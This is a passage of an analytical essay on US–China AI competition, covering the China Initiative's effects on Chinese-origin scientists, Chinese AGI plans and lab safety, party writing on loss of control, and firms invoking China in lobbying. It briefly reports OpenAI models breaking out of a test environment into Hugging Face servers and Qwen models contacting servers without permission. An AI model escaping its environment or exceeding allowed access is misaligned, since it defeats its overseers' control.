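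Because of this concession, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls Amodei's case for helping the US government develop new weapons "strange". Amodei has a partial answer. He hopes that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and that democratic intelligence services could weaken them from inside. He also wants an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and would treat some forms of mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity.

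But he warns in the same essay that a balance of power could leave each government free to repress its own population, who couldn't resist without powerful AI of their own. Withholding chips might help Chinese citizens more directly by leaving the police with less computing power, though the facial-recognition systems the police already own will keep working.

Some of the CCP's victims live abroad. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, Olsen (2022) described Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force certain people to return to China. According to the indictment, officials and their agents threatened one man's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn the man that his family would be harmed if he refused to return. US prosecutors charged nine people. The targets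 of such campaigns are often immigrants from China, so an American who fears the CCP has a reason to protect them. Treating them as suspects makes them less likely to go to the police.

### Suspicion of scientists

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges against him. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, according to Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage “Initiative” Brings Little Relief*. Of these, 88% were of Chinese ancestry, and most were not charged with economic espionage. About two dozen were academic scientists. Many cases concerned a failure to mention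 Chinese universities or state programmes on federal grant applications.

Olsen ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said his department was concerned with the Chinese government, the CCP and their agents, not with the Chinese people or people of Chinese descent, and that its actions had come from real worries about national security. But he admitted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a "harmful perception" that it treated people with family ties to China differently. Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) reports that he found no sign of bias, but Just Security calls the evidence of bias overwhelming.

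The 88% figure does not settle whether the investigators were fair, because even a fair investigation into spying for the Chinese state would probably find many suspects with Chinese backgrounds. A better test would compare people who left the same things off their forms, and see whether prosecutors charged those with Chinese names more often. The result could also be unfair without anyone being prejudiced. If investigators search for mistakes only on the forms of scientists with ties to China, they will find mistakes mostly among Chinese scientists, even if everyone else makes just as many. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, also found scant evidence that the initiative uncovered enough illegal activity to be worth the cost.

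For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 35% felt unwelcome in the United States.
- 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 65% worried about collaborating with people in China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
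- 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form.

The sample was not random, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this, together with respondents' wish to give an expected answer, probably exaggerates the harm. There was also no comparable survey from before 2018 to show how much had changed. Fear also had sources other than the government. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 67% pointed to government investigations, 65% to anti-Asian hate and violence, and 37% to worry that the American or the Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators for something they said or did.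 In the previous year, 83% had received insults outside work. Those insults made people more likely to want to leave, but fear and feeling unwelcome, which the researchers attribute to the China Initiative, had effects that the insults did not explain.

To measure how many scientists actually left, the team traced the addresses on more than 2.3 million scientific papers. By 2018 the number of junior scholars returning to China each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. Outside the life sciences it then rose faster, reaching five or six times the 2005–2010 level by 2021. Money and prestige in China were drawing people back before the initiative began, so the initiative at most added to their number. Those who returned are still a very small share of Chinese scientists in America. One was Song-Chun Zhu, who led a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los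 Angeles, and now heads an institute in Beijing that works on AGI. Whatever his reasons, his departure is a loss for Americans who want to keep ahead of China in AI.

The effects went beyond the courts and beyond people of Chinese descent. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, investigated scientists for undeclared foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that afterwards, scholars who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Almost all of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, though only about half were of Chinese heritage. *Pandora's Box* quotes the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, as saying that some government measures against Beijing had created "a difficult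 climate" for Asian colleagues.

*When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* connects such treatment to an older stereotype of Asians as highly competent but cold and untrustworthy. If Americans also see China as an enemy, that competence starts to look dangerous. The bias may differ between men and women, though. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) found, in the words of its subtitle, "penalties for men, bonuses for women".

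### Suspicion in AI

None of those investigations was a response to arguments about superintelligence, so they show what suspicion of China can do in general. There is less evidence from AI itself. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote on his blog that Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of his decision. He kept his other reasons private and said he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with such statements. (Another researcher whose name is spelled the same way went from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent.) This is one person's account, but it shows that a company can lose a researcher partly because of how it talks about a rival.

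In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they were majority-owned by firms based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that no other leading AI company had gone so far. The rule depends on who owns a company, not on the ancestry of the people who work there. A Chinese citizen who works for a bank in Paris can use the models, but a Frenchwoman who works for the Paris office of a Chinese firm cannot. The rule therefore doesn't treat everyone with a Chinese name as suspect, though it could still hurt people who have nothing to do with the party.

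In a December 2024 keynote at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the MIT professor Rosalind Picard showed a slide about a Chinese student whom a university had expelled for using AI. The student's excuse was that nobody at school had taught morals or values. The slide added that most Chinese people Picard knew were honest. During questions, an audience member pointed out that this was the only nationality she had mentioned. Picard and the organisers apologised. The incident is a clear example of someone judging a nation by one person and having to add an exception for everyone else, but it is weak evidence about the effects of the debate over a race for AGI because it had nothing to do with that race.

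In 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" when he held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, according to Transformer. The label may be partly right, since prominent Chinese academics often advise their government. But calling the scientists officials makes their arguments about risk sound like messages from Beijing, which people can then dismiss without asking whether they are true.

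American companies have real secrets to protect. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips for the benefit of China. But nationality is a very poor test for spying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers from China and two of them are spies. If a screening process catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag about 52 people, of whom 50 are innocent. Watching for suspicious behaviour, such as an employee copying thousands of files to a personal account, burdens innocent people less and also catches American thieves.

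### Is it enough to say "CCP"?

A writer can avoid the most obvious conflation by naming the Chinese Communist Party instead of "China", at least when the party is the actor in question. Anthropic does this in its paper on competition with China, and adds that it does not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people. Naming the party doesn't fully solve the problem, partly because the party itself rejects the distinction between party and people.

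In July 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, said that the Chinese people were "completely distinct" from the CCP. Six weeks later Xi declared that the Chinese people would never allow anyone to separate the party from them or set them against it. The list experiments suggest that neither man was right. The party would have said the same whatever its real support, so Xi's statement is not evidence that the distinction is false, but it does help predict how people in China will react to the term "CCP". Officials tend to hear a call to overthrow them, and some citizens hear an insult to a government they support.

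The distinction may also never reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the CCP as a threat. In that paragraph, Amodei also expresses his respect for the Chinese people and his concern for what they would suffer. A Chinese recruitment firm's version stayed closer to the original but changed "CCP" to "large state entities", which preserved the argument about authoritarian misuse. The publishers were probably censoring themselves, according to the article.

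### Companies that can't refuse

The most important reply for the AI debate is that engineers and party leaders do want different things, but that the difference will have little effect. Amodei said DeepSeek's staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology" and that he did not see them as adversaries, but he added that they are beholden to an authoritarian government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The state can also put pressure on companies in other ways. In 2020 the entrepreneur Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, and within two weeks they had halted the stock market flotation of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history.

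American officials can compel companies too, but an American company has a better chance of refusing. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's phone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case once it had found another way in. No Chinese company could expect to resist its country's security services so openly. The good intentions of DeepSeek's researchers therefore don't make the company's AI safe from the party.

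This reply can be overstated. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP "would have had first access". The party could certainly have demanded access, but whether officials would have understood what the laboratory had built, and asked for it before anyone else could use it, depends on how closely they watch such companies. Anthropic also cites the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek's models, but this is weak evidence of the company's loyalties because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted a downloadable model from Meta.

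The state's power to compel a company also doesn't mean that the two share the same ideas or goals. Several heads of Chinese AI companies talk about building AGI, while the government's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that China is "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate". That is a fair description of its companies, its universities and much of its bureaucracy, but it is less true of the few people who would decide what to do with a decisive strategic advantage. The internal debate matters most before China has such an advantage, when companies choose what to build and regulators choose what to allow.

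### "America" and "democracies"

"America" can likewise mean the president, the federal government, a handful of AI companies or about 340 million people, and they want different things. Some American chip companies want to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants to stop them, and each says its policy will keep America ahead. The American government's aims are better evidence of Americans' values than the CCP's aims are of Chinese people's values, because American voters chose their president. But Donald Trump won just under half of the votes in 2024, and many of his voters were probably thinking about issues such as grocery prices.

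People also suffer for their links with America. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its Chinese employees.

"Democracies" is an even looser word. Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in AI and that they hold a substantial lead in computing power. The second claim is true if Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, Taiwanese factories and American designs are counted together. But these countries do not act as one. A Dutch voter helps choose the government that regulates the lithography machines, but has no vote on what the United States does with a model trained on chips made with them. Companies from democratic countries have also built large data centres in countries that are not democracies, and Amodei warns that the governments there could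 seize them.

"Democracies must lead" currently means that a few American companies should stay ahead of their Chinese competitors, under laws that American politicians write. Someone might well accept that, but they would be trusting particular executives and a particular government, which the word "democracies" obscures. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and has more to lose than almost any other democracy if the CCP pulls ahead, but its voters can't remove anyone who controls the models that run on those chips.

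## Whether China's leaders seek superintelligence and fear losing control of it

No Chinese leader has announced a plan to build superintelligence. Yet premise A4 of the domination argument is that the rival is trying to take the lead in AI, and premise B2 of the recklessness argument is that its developers and officials take less care than ours. Both are claims about the party leadership, a few ministries and perhaps a dozen companies. Outsiders can't attend their meetings, so they have to rely on published plans, spending, the models that Chinese laboratories release and a growing number of articles in party journals.

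### The official plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI with many uses, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks a reader could safely take it that way in 2017. (Zilan Qian studies Chinese AI policy at the Oxford China Policy Lab.)

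The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council announced in August 2025, promotes the use of AI. Officials want the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the document, whose most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with demographic decline. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way will want it used throughout the economy and will care less about who has the most powerful model.

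The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is harder to read this way because it lists a commitment to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" as a separate task from building general-purpose large models. Qian concludes that the term can no longer simply mean AI with many uses. But "explore" is cautious wording, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

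Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He sees AI+ as a continuation of the party's view of the technology six years earlier. The most persuasive evidence for his position is that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's advanced chips. The largest training runs need huge numbers of these chips working together, and China has too few, divided among competing companies. A state that believed superintelligence was close would have a strong reason to pool them. Beijing has also largely turned away Nvidia's H200 chips since Washington lifted its ban on selling them, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. It would probably have accepted them if it expected the decisive contest within two years.

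Some of the Chinese government's other priorities also slow AI down. On 24 October 2026 the State Council told provincial authorities to take a "steady and cautious" approach to AI in labour-intensive industries and to assess the risk to jobs before approving large projects, as Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the evidence about chips, because a government could protect factory workers and still race to develop more advanced AI.

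Some party theorists can describe AI as a mere tool for growth and still have large ambitions for it. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a party journal, Yang (2026) argues that people should want AI that extends human abilities rather than a separate "mind". He warns that myths about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. But he also wants China to use "extraordinary measures" and its "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and talent on a few goals, and he complains that Chinese researchers have been better at following than at leading. Someone with his views could want China to have the world's best AI without thinking about superintelligence.

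### What the laboratories want

Heads of Chinese AI companies are much less reserved than the planners.

| Company | Leader | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | The company has bet on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text |
| Alibaba | Wu Yongming | AI that works in the physical world can gather its own data, upgrade its own design and surpass its training |
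| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Zhang Peng | A model should act on the world, learn from the results and modify itself |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | AGI must combine text with images, sound and other inputs |

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Alibaba's Eddie Wu is an exception. He told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, presents him as a sincere believer. The editor who introduced the article also found Wu sincere, but thought the rise in Alibaba's share price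 probably explained more of the company's new tone.

Spending is better evidence of intent than speeches. Alibaba, China's biggest spender on AI, promised about $50 billion over three years, far less than its American competitors spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", by which he means efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He attributes this to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policies, so it may not last if the constraints ease.

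Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a slower route than American laboratories, which expect recursive self-improvement through software alone. In the Chinese version Qian describes, engineers connect a robot to a "world model", a system that predicts the results of its actions. The robot acts, and the difference between the predicted and actual results becomes training data for the next version. This loop can't run much faster than the robots can move. The approach suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, which Qian suspects is partly why it is popular in China.

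### A race under other names

The best case against Sheehan and Chan is that they rely too much on the terms Chinese officials and companies use for their work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that trained on records of its own tool use. The institute claimed the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. An American laboratory might have announced either result as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but neither the institute nor MiniMax used the term. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI, so a laboratory can get close to self-improving AI without setting out to build it.

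The government also has closer contact with believers in AGI than its plans suggest. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the world, act in it and adapt to it, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring alternative routes to AGI, including ones that give AI a physical presence. If one of those routes works, analysts who judge China's progress by counting data centres will have used the wrong measure. *China's Advanced AI Research*, an earlier study from the same Washington research centre, CSET, says that advances might take forms that laypeople would not recognise as intelligence.

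Aschenbrenner's version of A4 does not depend on a race already being under way. He claims in *Situational Awareness* that the CCP has "a clear path to being competitive" once it takes AGI seriously. The Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI, though tentative, is at least the kind of change he predicted.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much each kind of evidence should count. Suppose someone begins with a 30% suspicion that the Chinese government is secretly racing for superintelligence. A government that was racing might keep quiet about it 60% of the time, and one that wasn't would have nothing to announce 90% of the time. Silence then lowers the suspicion only to 22%. But if a racing government would fail to pool its chips only 30% of the time, against 95% for a government that wasn't racing, the absence of pooling lowers it further, to 8%. (These figures are guesses, and the calculation treats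 the two clues as independent. A government good enough at secrecy could hide both.)

Sheehan and Chan are probably right about the leadership as of 2026. Their argument is weaker for the companies, several of which say they want AGI and are automating their own research. A4 could therefore come true without Xi deciding to race, because a company might build a very capable system for commercial reasons and the party could then take it over. The evidence does weaken the claim that a Chinese Manhattan Project is already under way, with the state's chips and best scientists in one place.

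### Safety practices in Chinese laboratories

Whether AI built in China would be more likely to escape control depends first on what Chinese laboratories do about safety. By Anthropic's count, few of them had published any safety evaluations by 2025, so outsiders can check very little. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Zhipu and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. But Elon Musk's xAI also got a D, so the gap between the best and worst American companies was about as large as the gap between the countries.

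Chinese research on AI safety is growing from a low base. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, counted about 26 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the year to May 2025, up from about 11 a month the year before. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and papers do not make a company's models safe, but they show that China has people who could recognise a dangerous model. These include the eminent scientists Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Both helped to start a series of meetings on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists. In April 2026 participants in London signed a statement warning that people with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua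 Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Chinese developers can try to make a model safer and still fall short, as Moonshot did in late 2026. Colville reports that the company's engineers removed dangerous material about hacking from a model's training data, but that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a leading test of cyber skills. This concerns misuse more than escape, though hacking skills would also help a model escape from the computer it runs on. Researchers have also seen Alibaba's Qwen models contact the company's servers without permission, although follow-up work suggests this was probably an accident.

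In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No Chinese laboratory is known to have had as serious an incident. That may be because American models are more capable, or because a Chinese company might not have disclosed such an incident, whereas an American company did.

### Who hears the bad news

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China had built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing, so that local officials could not hold the reports back. Local officials in Wuhan obstructed the reporting anyway. The government did not tell the public that the virus was passing between people until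 20 January. By then it had spread well beyond the city.

A similar failure led to the Chernobyl disaster. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor of the same type in Lithuania saw that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers knew about the fault, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. In April 1986 the operators pressed the button that inserted the rods, and the reactor exploded. Both cases support B2, because information that might have prevented or limited a disaster existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

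The reply that has attracted the most attention comes from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who discussed Chinese AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. Shih argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so obsessed with staying in power that it would see an AI nobody controls as a threat to its rule, just as it sees an independent church or trade union. He expects it would place officials in government agencies and companies to watch for such an AI. On this view, distrust of the party's motives is a reason to expect it to act against a rogue AI.

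Beijing can act fast. It wiped out most of China's private tutoring industry within months in 2021, and it locked down Wuhan, a city of eleven million people, three days after admitting how the virus spread. But in both cases the leaders already knew what they wanted to stop. To stop a dangerous AI system, an engineer has to notice the problem, the warning has to reach someone with authority, and that person has to act. Shih's argument is about whether leaders would act, while Wuhan and Chernobyl bear on whether the warning would reach them. To use invented numbers, if a Chinese warning has a 40% chance of reaching the top and the leaders would act on 90% of those they hear, they stop 36% of the problems that engineers notice. An American system that passes on 80% of warnings and acts on 45% of those also stops 36%. Someone can therefore accept everything Shih says about the party and still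 not know which country is safer.

An official the party sends to watch a laboratory might not help much either. If the company's success also helps his career, he has a reason to describe a worrying result as a minor fault. An engineer who wants to raise the alarm would have to go privately to the right office, because publishing the evidence, as an American whistleblower might, could put her in prison.

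Existing regulation gives Shih's argument less support than it seems to. Since August 2023 companies have had to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. A technical standard calls for testing a model on at least 2,000 questions and lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". These rules are stricter than anything most American companies face, but they mainly cover chatbots' answers to users, and they exempt AI that a company uses only for its own research. A system that improves itself would be most likely to escape during such research, months before anyone offered it to the public. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which could close the gap.

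### Two meanings of control

Around 16 November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan's assessment carries some weight because Sheehan is also one of the main sources for the view that the party treats AI as an economic tool.

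The article has limits as evidence. Some Chinese readers take the phrase 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Some readers also think the article expressed the journal's own view and did not signal a change in policy. The article contained no call to slow down.

In January People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said the usual way of training models, in which people rate their answers, would very likely fail on a superintelligence. He thought it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger it could not escape. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published the interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry". In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain "under human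 control", a line ChinaTalk quotes in *China's Mythos Moment*.

A week later, after the Hugging Face incident, Zhong (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and he explained Bostrom's example of a machine that covers the earth in paperclips because it has no other goal. Zhong also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety and criticised European rules for holding back innovation. This position suits a party journal because it presents China as the sensible country between the two, though his criticism of the United States is fair.

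When Chinese officials talk about AI and control, they often mean the party's control over people. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, an introduction to a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, Halter (2026) argues that the party mostly worries that AI will weaken its grip on politics. In November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind". The dangers he meant included deepfakes, biased algorithms and the manipulation of what people think, Hoje Macau reports in *Segurança Nacional* (2026).

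Fu's remedies included stronger central leadership by the party and a national network that would use AI to combine data from many state agencies and detect threats in real time. These proposals complicate Shih's argument because a leadership that fears losing control over its citizens may give AI more access to the state, which would make an uncontrolled AI system more dangerous. The fear of losing control over citizens and the fear of losing control over AI lead to the same policy when a model helps people organise protests and also resists correction, but to opposite policies when the state uses the model to watch protesters.

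### "Development is paramount"

At a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in December 2026, several senior Chinese figures in AI discussed recent calls from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow frontier development. Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that they said China should not slow its own industry without good reason. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

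They took the danger seriously. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, behaviour close to what Western researchers call loss of control. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and they thought Beijing and Washington could cooperate on safety.

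The session's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, raised the main difficulty with Gao's proposal when he warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. In that case, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems. They have to either slow a wider class of models or let companies build them and find out which are dangerous. Gong's aviation example has the same weakness. Engineers can test a wing until it breaks and learn from the result, but a company that tests a superintelligence until it escapes may not be able to.

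Gao and Gong only advise the government, but their views match the official line. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a July commentary that takes its title from Xi's comparison of AI to a swift horse, says that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is recklessness. When an opinion article in the New York Times predicted in November that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies, the party-run Global Times dismissed it as fiction in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*. That denial is weak evidence, because a party-run newspaper would deny any planned clampdown until it began. The forum is better evidence, because the speakers had thought about self-improving AI and still did not want to slow down.

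B2 therefore remains plausible but unproven. Chinese companies publish less about safety than American ones, and their employees take a greater risk if they speak out. But the party has begun to discuss loss of control in its most authoritative journal, and it has more power than any American agency to stop a company from building something. How careful a laboratory is may matter more than which of the two countries it is in.

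### Three misread programmes

Outsiders have tried before to work out what a secretive rival was building. In 1939, physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would make an atomic bomb, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before and the refugees knew how good their former colleagues were. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Americans didn't know this and began building theirs at full speed. In late 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, since Germany had been his reason for joining, but almost everyone else stayed.

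The second mistake was the belief in a "missile gap". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could field 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

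In both cases, people assumed that the rival was doing what it was able to do. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds the same habit in American talk about Chinese AI, where people mistake a stated ambition for an achievement and a resource for a useful capability. An analyst can learn about as much from China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as from Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages, and can learn more from China's chips and data centres.

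Governments can also underestimate a rival's weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed plague and smallpox as weapons. Western governments had suspicions but badly underestimated the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Anyone relying on official statements, or on the absence of visible military laboratories, would have concluded that the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty.

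Three famous cases are not a fair sample, so they can't show which mistake is more common, but they do suggest where each is likely. A large Chinese effort to pool advanced chips would, like the missiles, be hard to hide for long, because data centres are visible from space and use a lot of power. The lack of evidence for such an effort is therefore fairly reassuring. A small team automating AI research inside an ordinary company would be more like Biopreparat, because its computers would look like any other company's and its managers could truthfully say that they were developing products for the AI+ Initiative.

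Accidents may be harder to detect than either. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and then shut it down, foreign governments might wait just as long to learn of it, unless Beijing adopted the compulsory reporting that Gong Ke wants and shared the reports.

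## How companies and governments invoke the rival

Governments that can't see what a rival is building have to rely on people who claim to know, and some of those people want money or a change in the law. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI began warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells the story, says that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. The story comes from one magazine's reporting, so it deserves some caution. Altman could point to the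 plan to lead the world in AI that Beijing published in July 2017, but that plan was very different from the secret crash programme he described.

### Facebook in the Senate

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, appeared before the US Senate after the research firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help. According to the official congressional record, Zuckerberg first suggested two privacy principles for legislation. He then said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that the law must leave American companies room to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". This is milder than critics make it sound, since he accepted a restriction in the same sentence. His prepared notes, which a news photographer captured, were blunter. Quartz's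 *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes the reply he had planned if a senator suggested splitting up the company, that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies".

Quartz pointed out that China's face-recognition companies had grown in large part because the government openly used their products for surveillance. If so, a consent rule was not the reason American companies lagged behind.

Zuckerberg had also spent years trying to get Facebook back into China, which had blocked it since 2009. He had learned Mandarin and had visited as recently as October 2017, according to Fortune's *Only in America Are Lawmakers This Clueless About China* (2018). At a later Senate hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams alleged that the company had misled Congress about its dealings with the Chinese government. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes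 her account. In July 2020 Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook was a "proudly American company". On the same day, TikTok's chief executive, Kevin Mayer, complained of attacks "disguised as patriotism", according to The China Project's *TikTok CEO* (2020). Mayer also had a commercial interest, since TikTok had a Chinese owner and wanted to stay in the American market.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, found that industry had used the same argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. In 2019 a writer at The Intercept objected that hardly anyone explained what beating China at AI would mean, and added that if the prize was a better system for watching citizens, "Second place sounds more than fine." This is a good reply to Zuckerberg on face recognition, but a weaker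 one to people who expect AI to decide wars.

### The commission and the Pentagon

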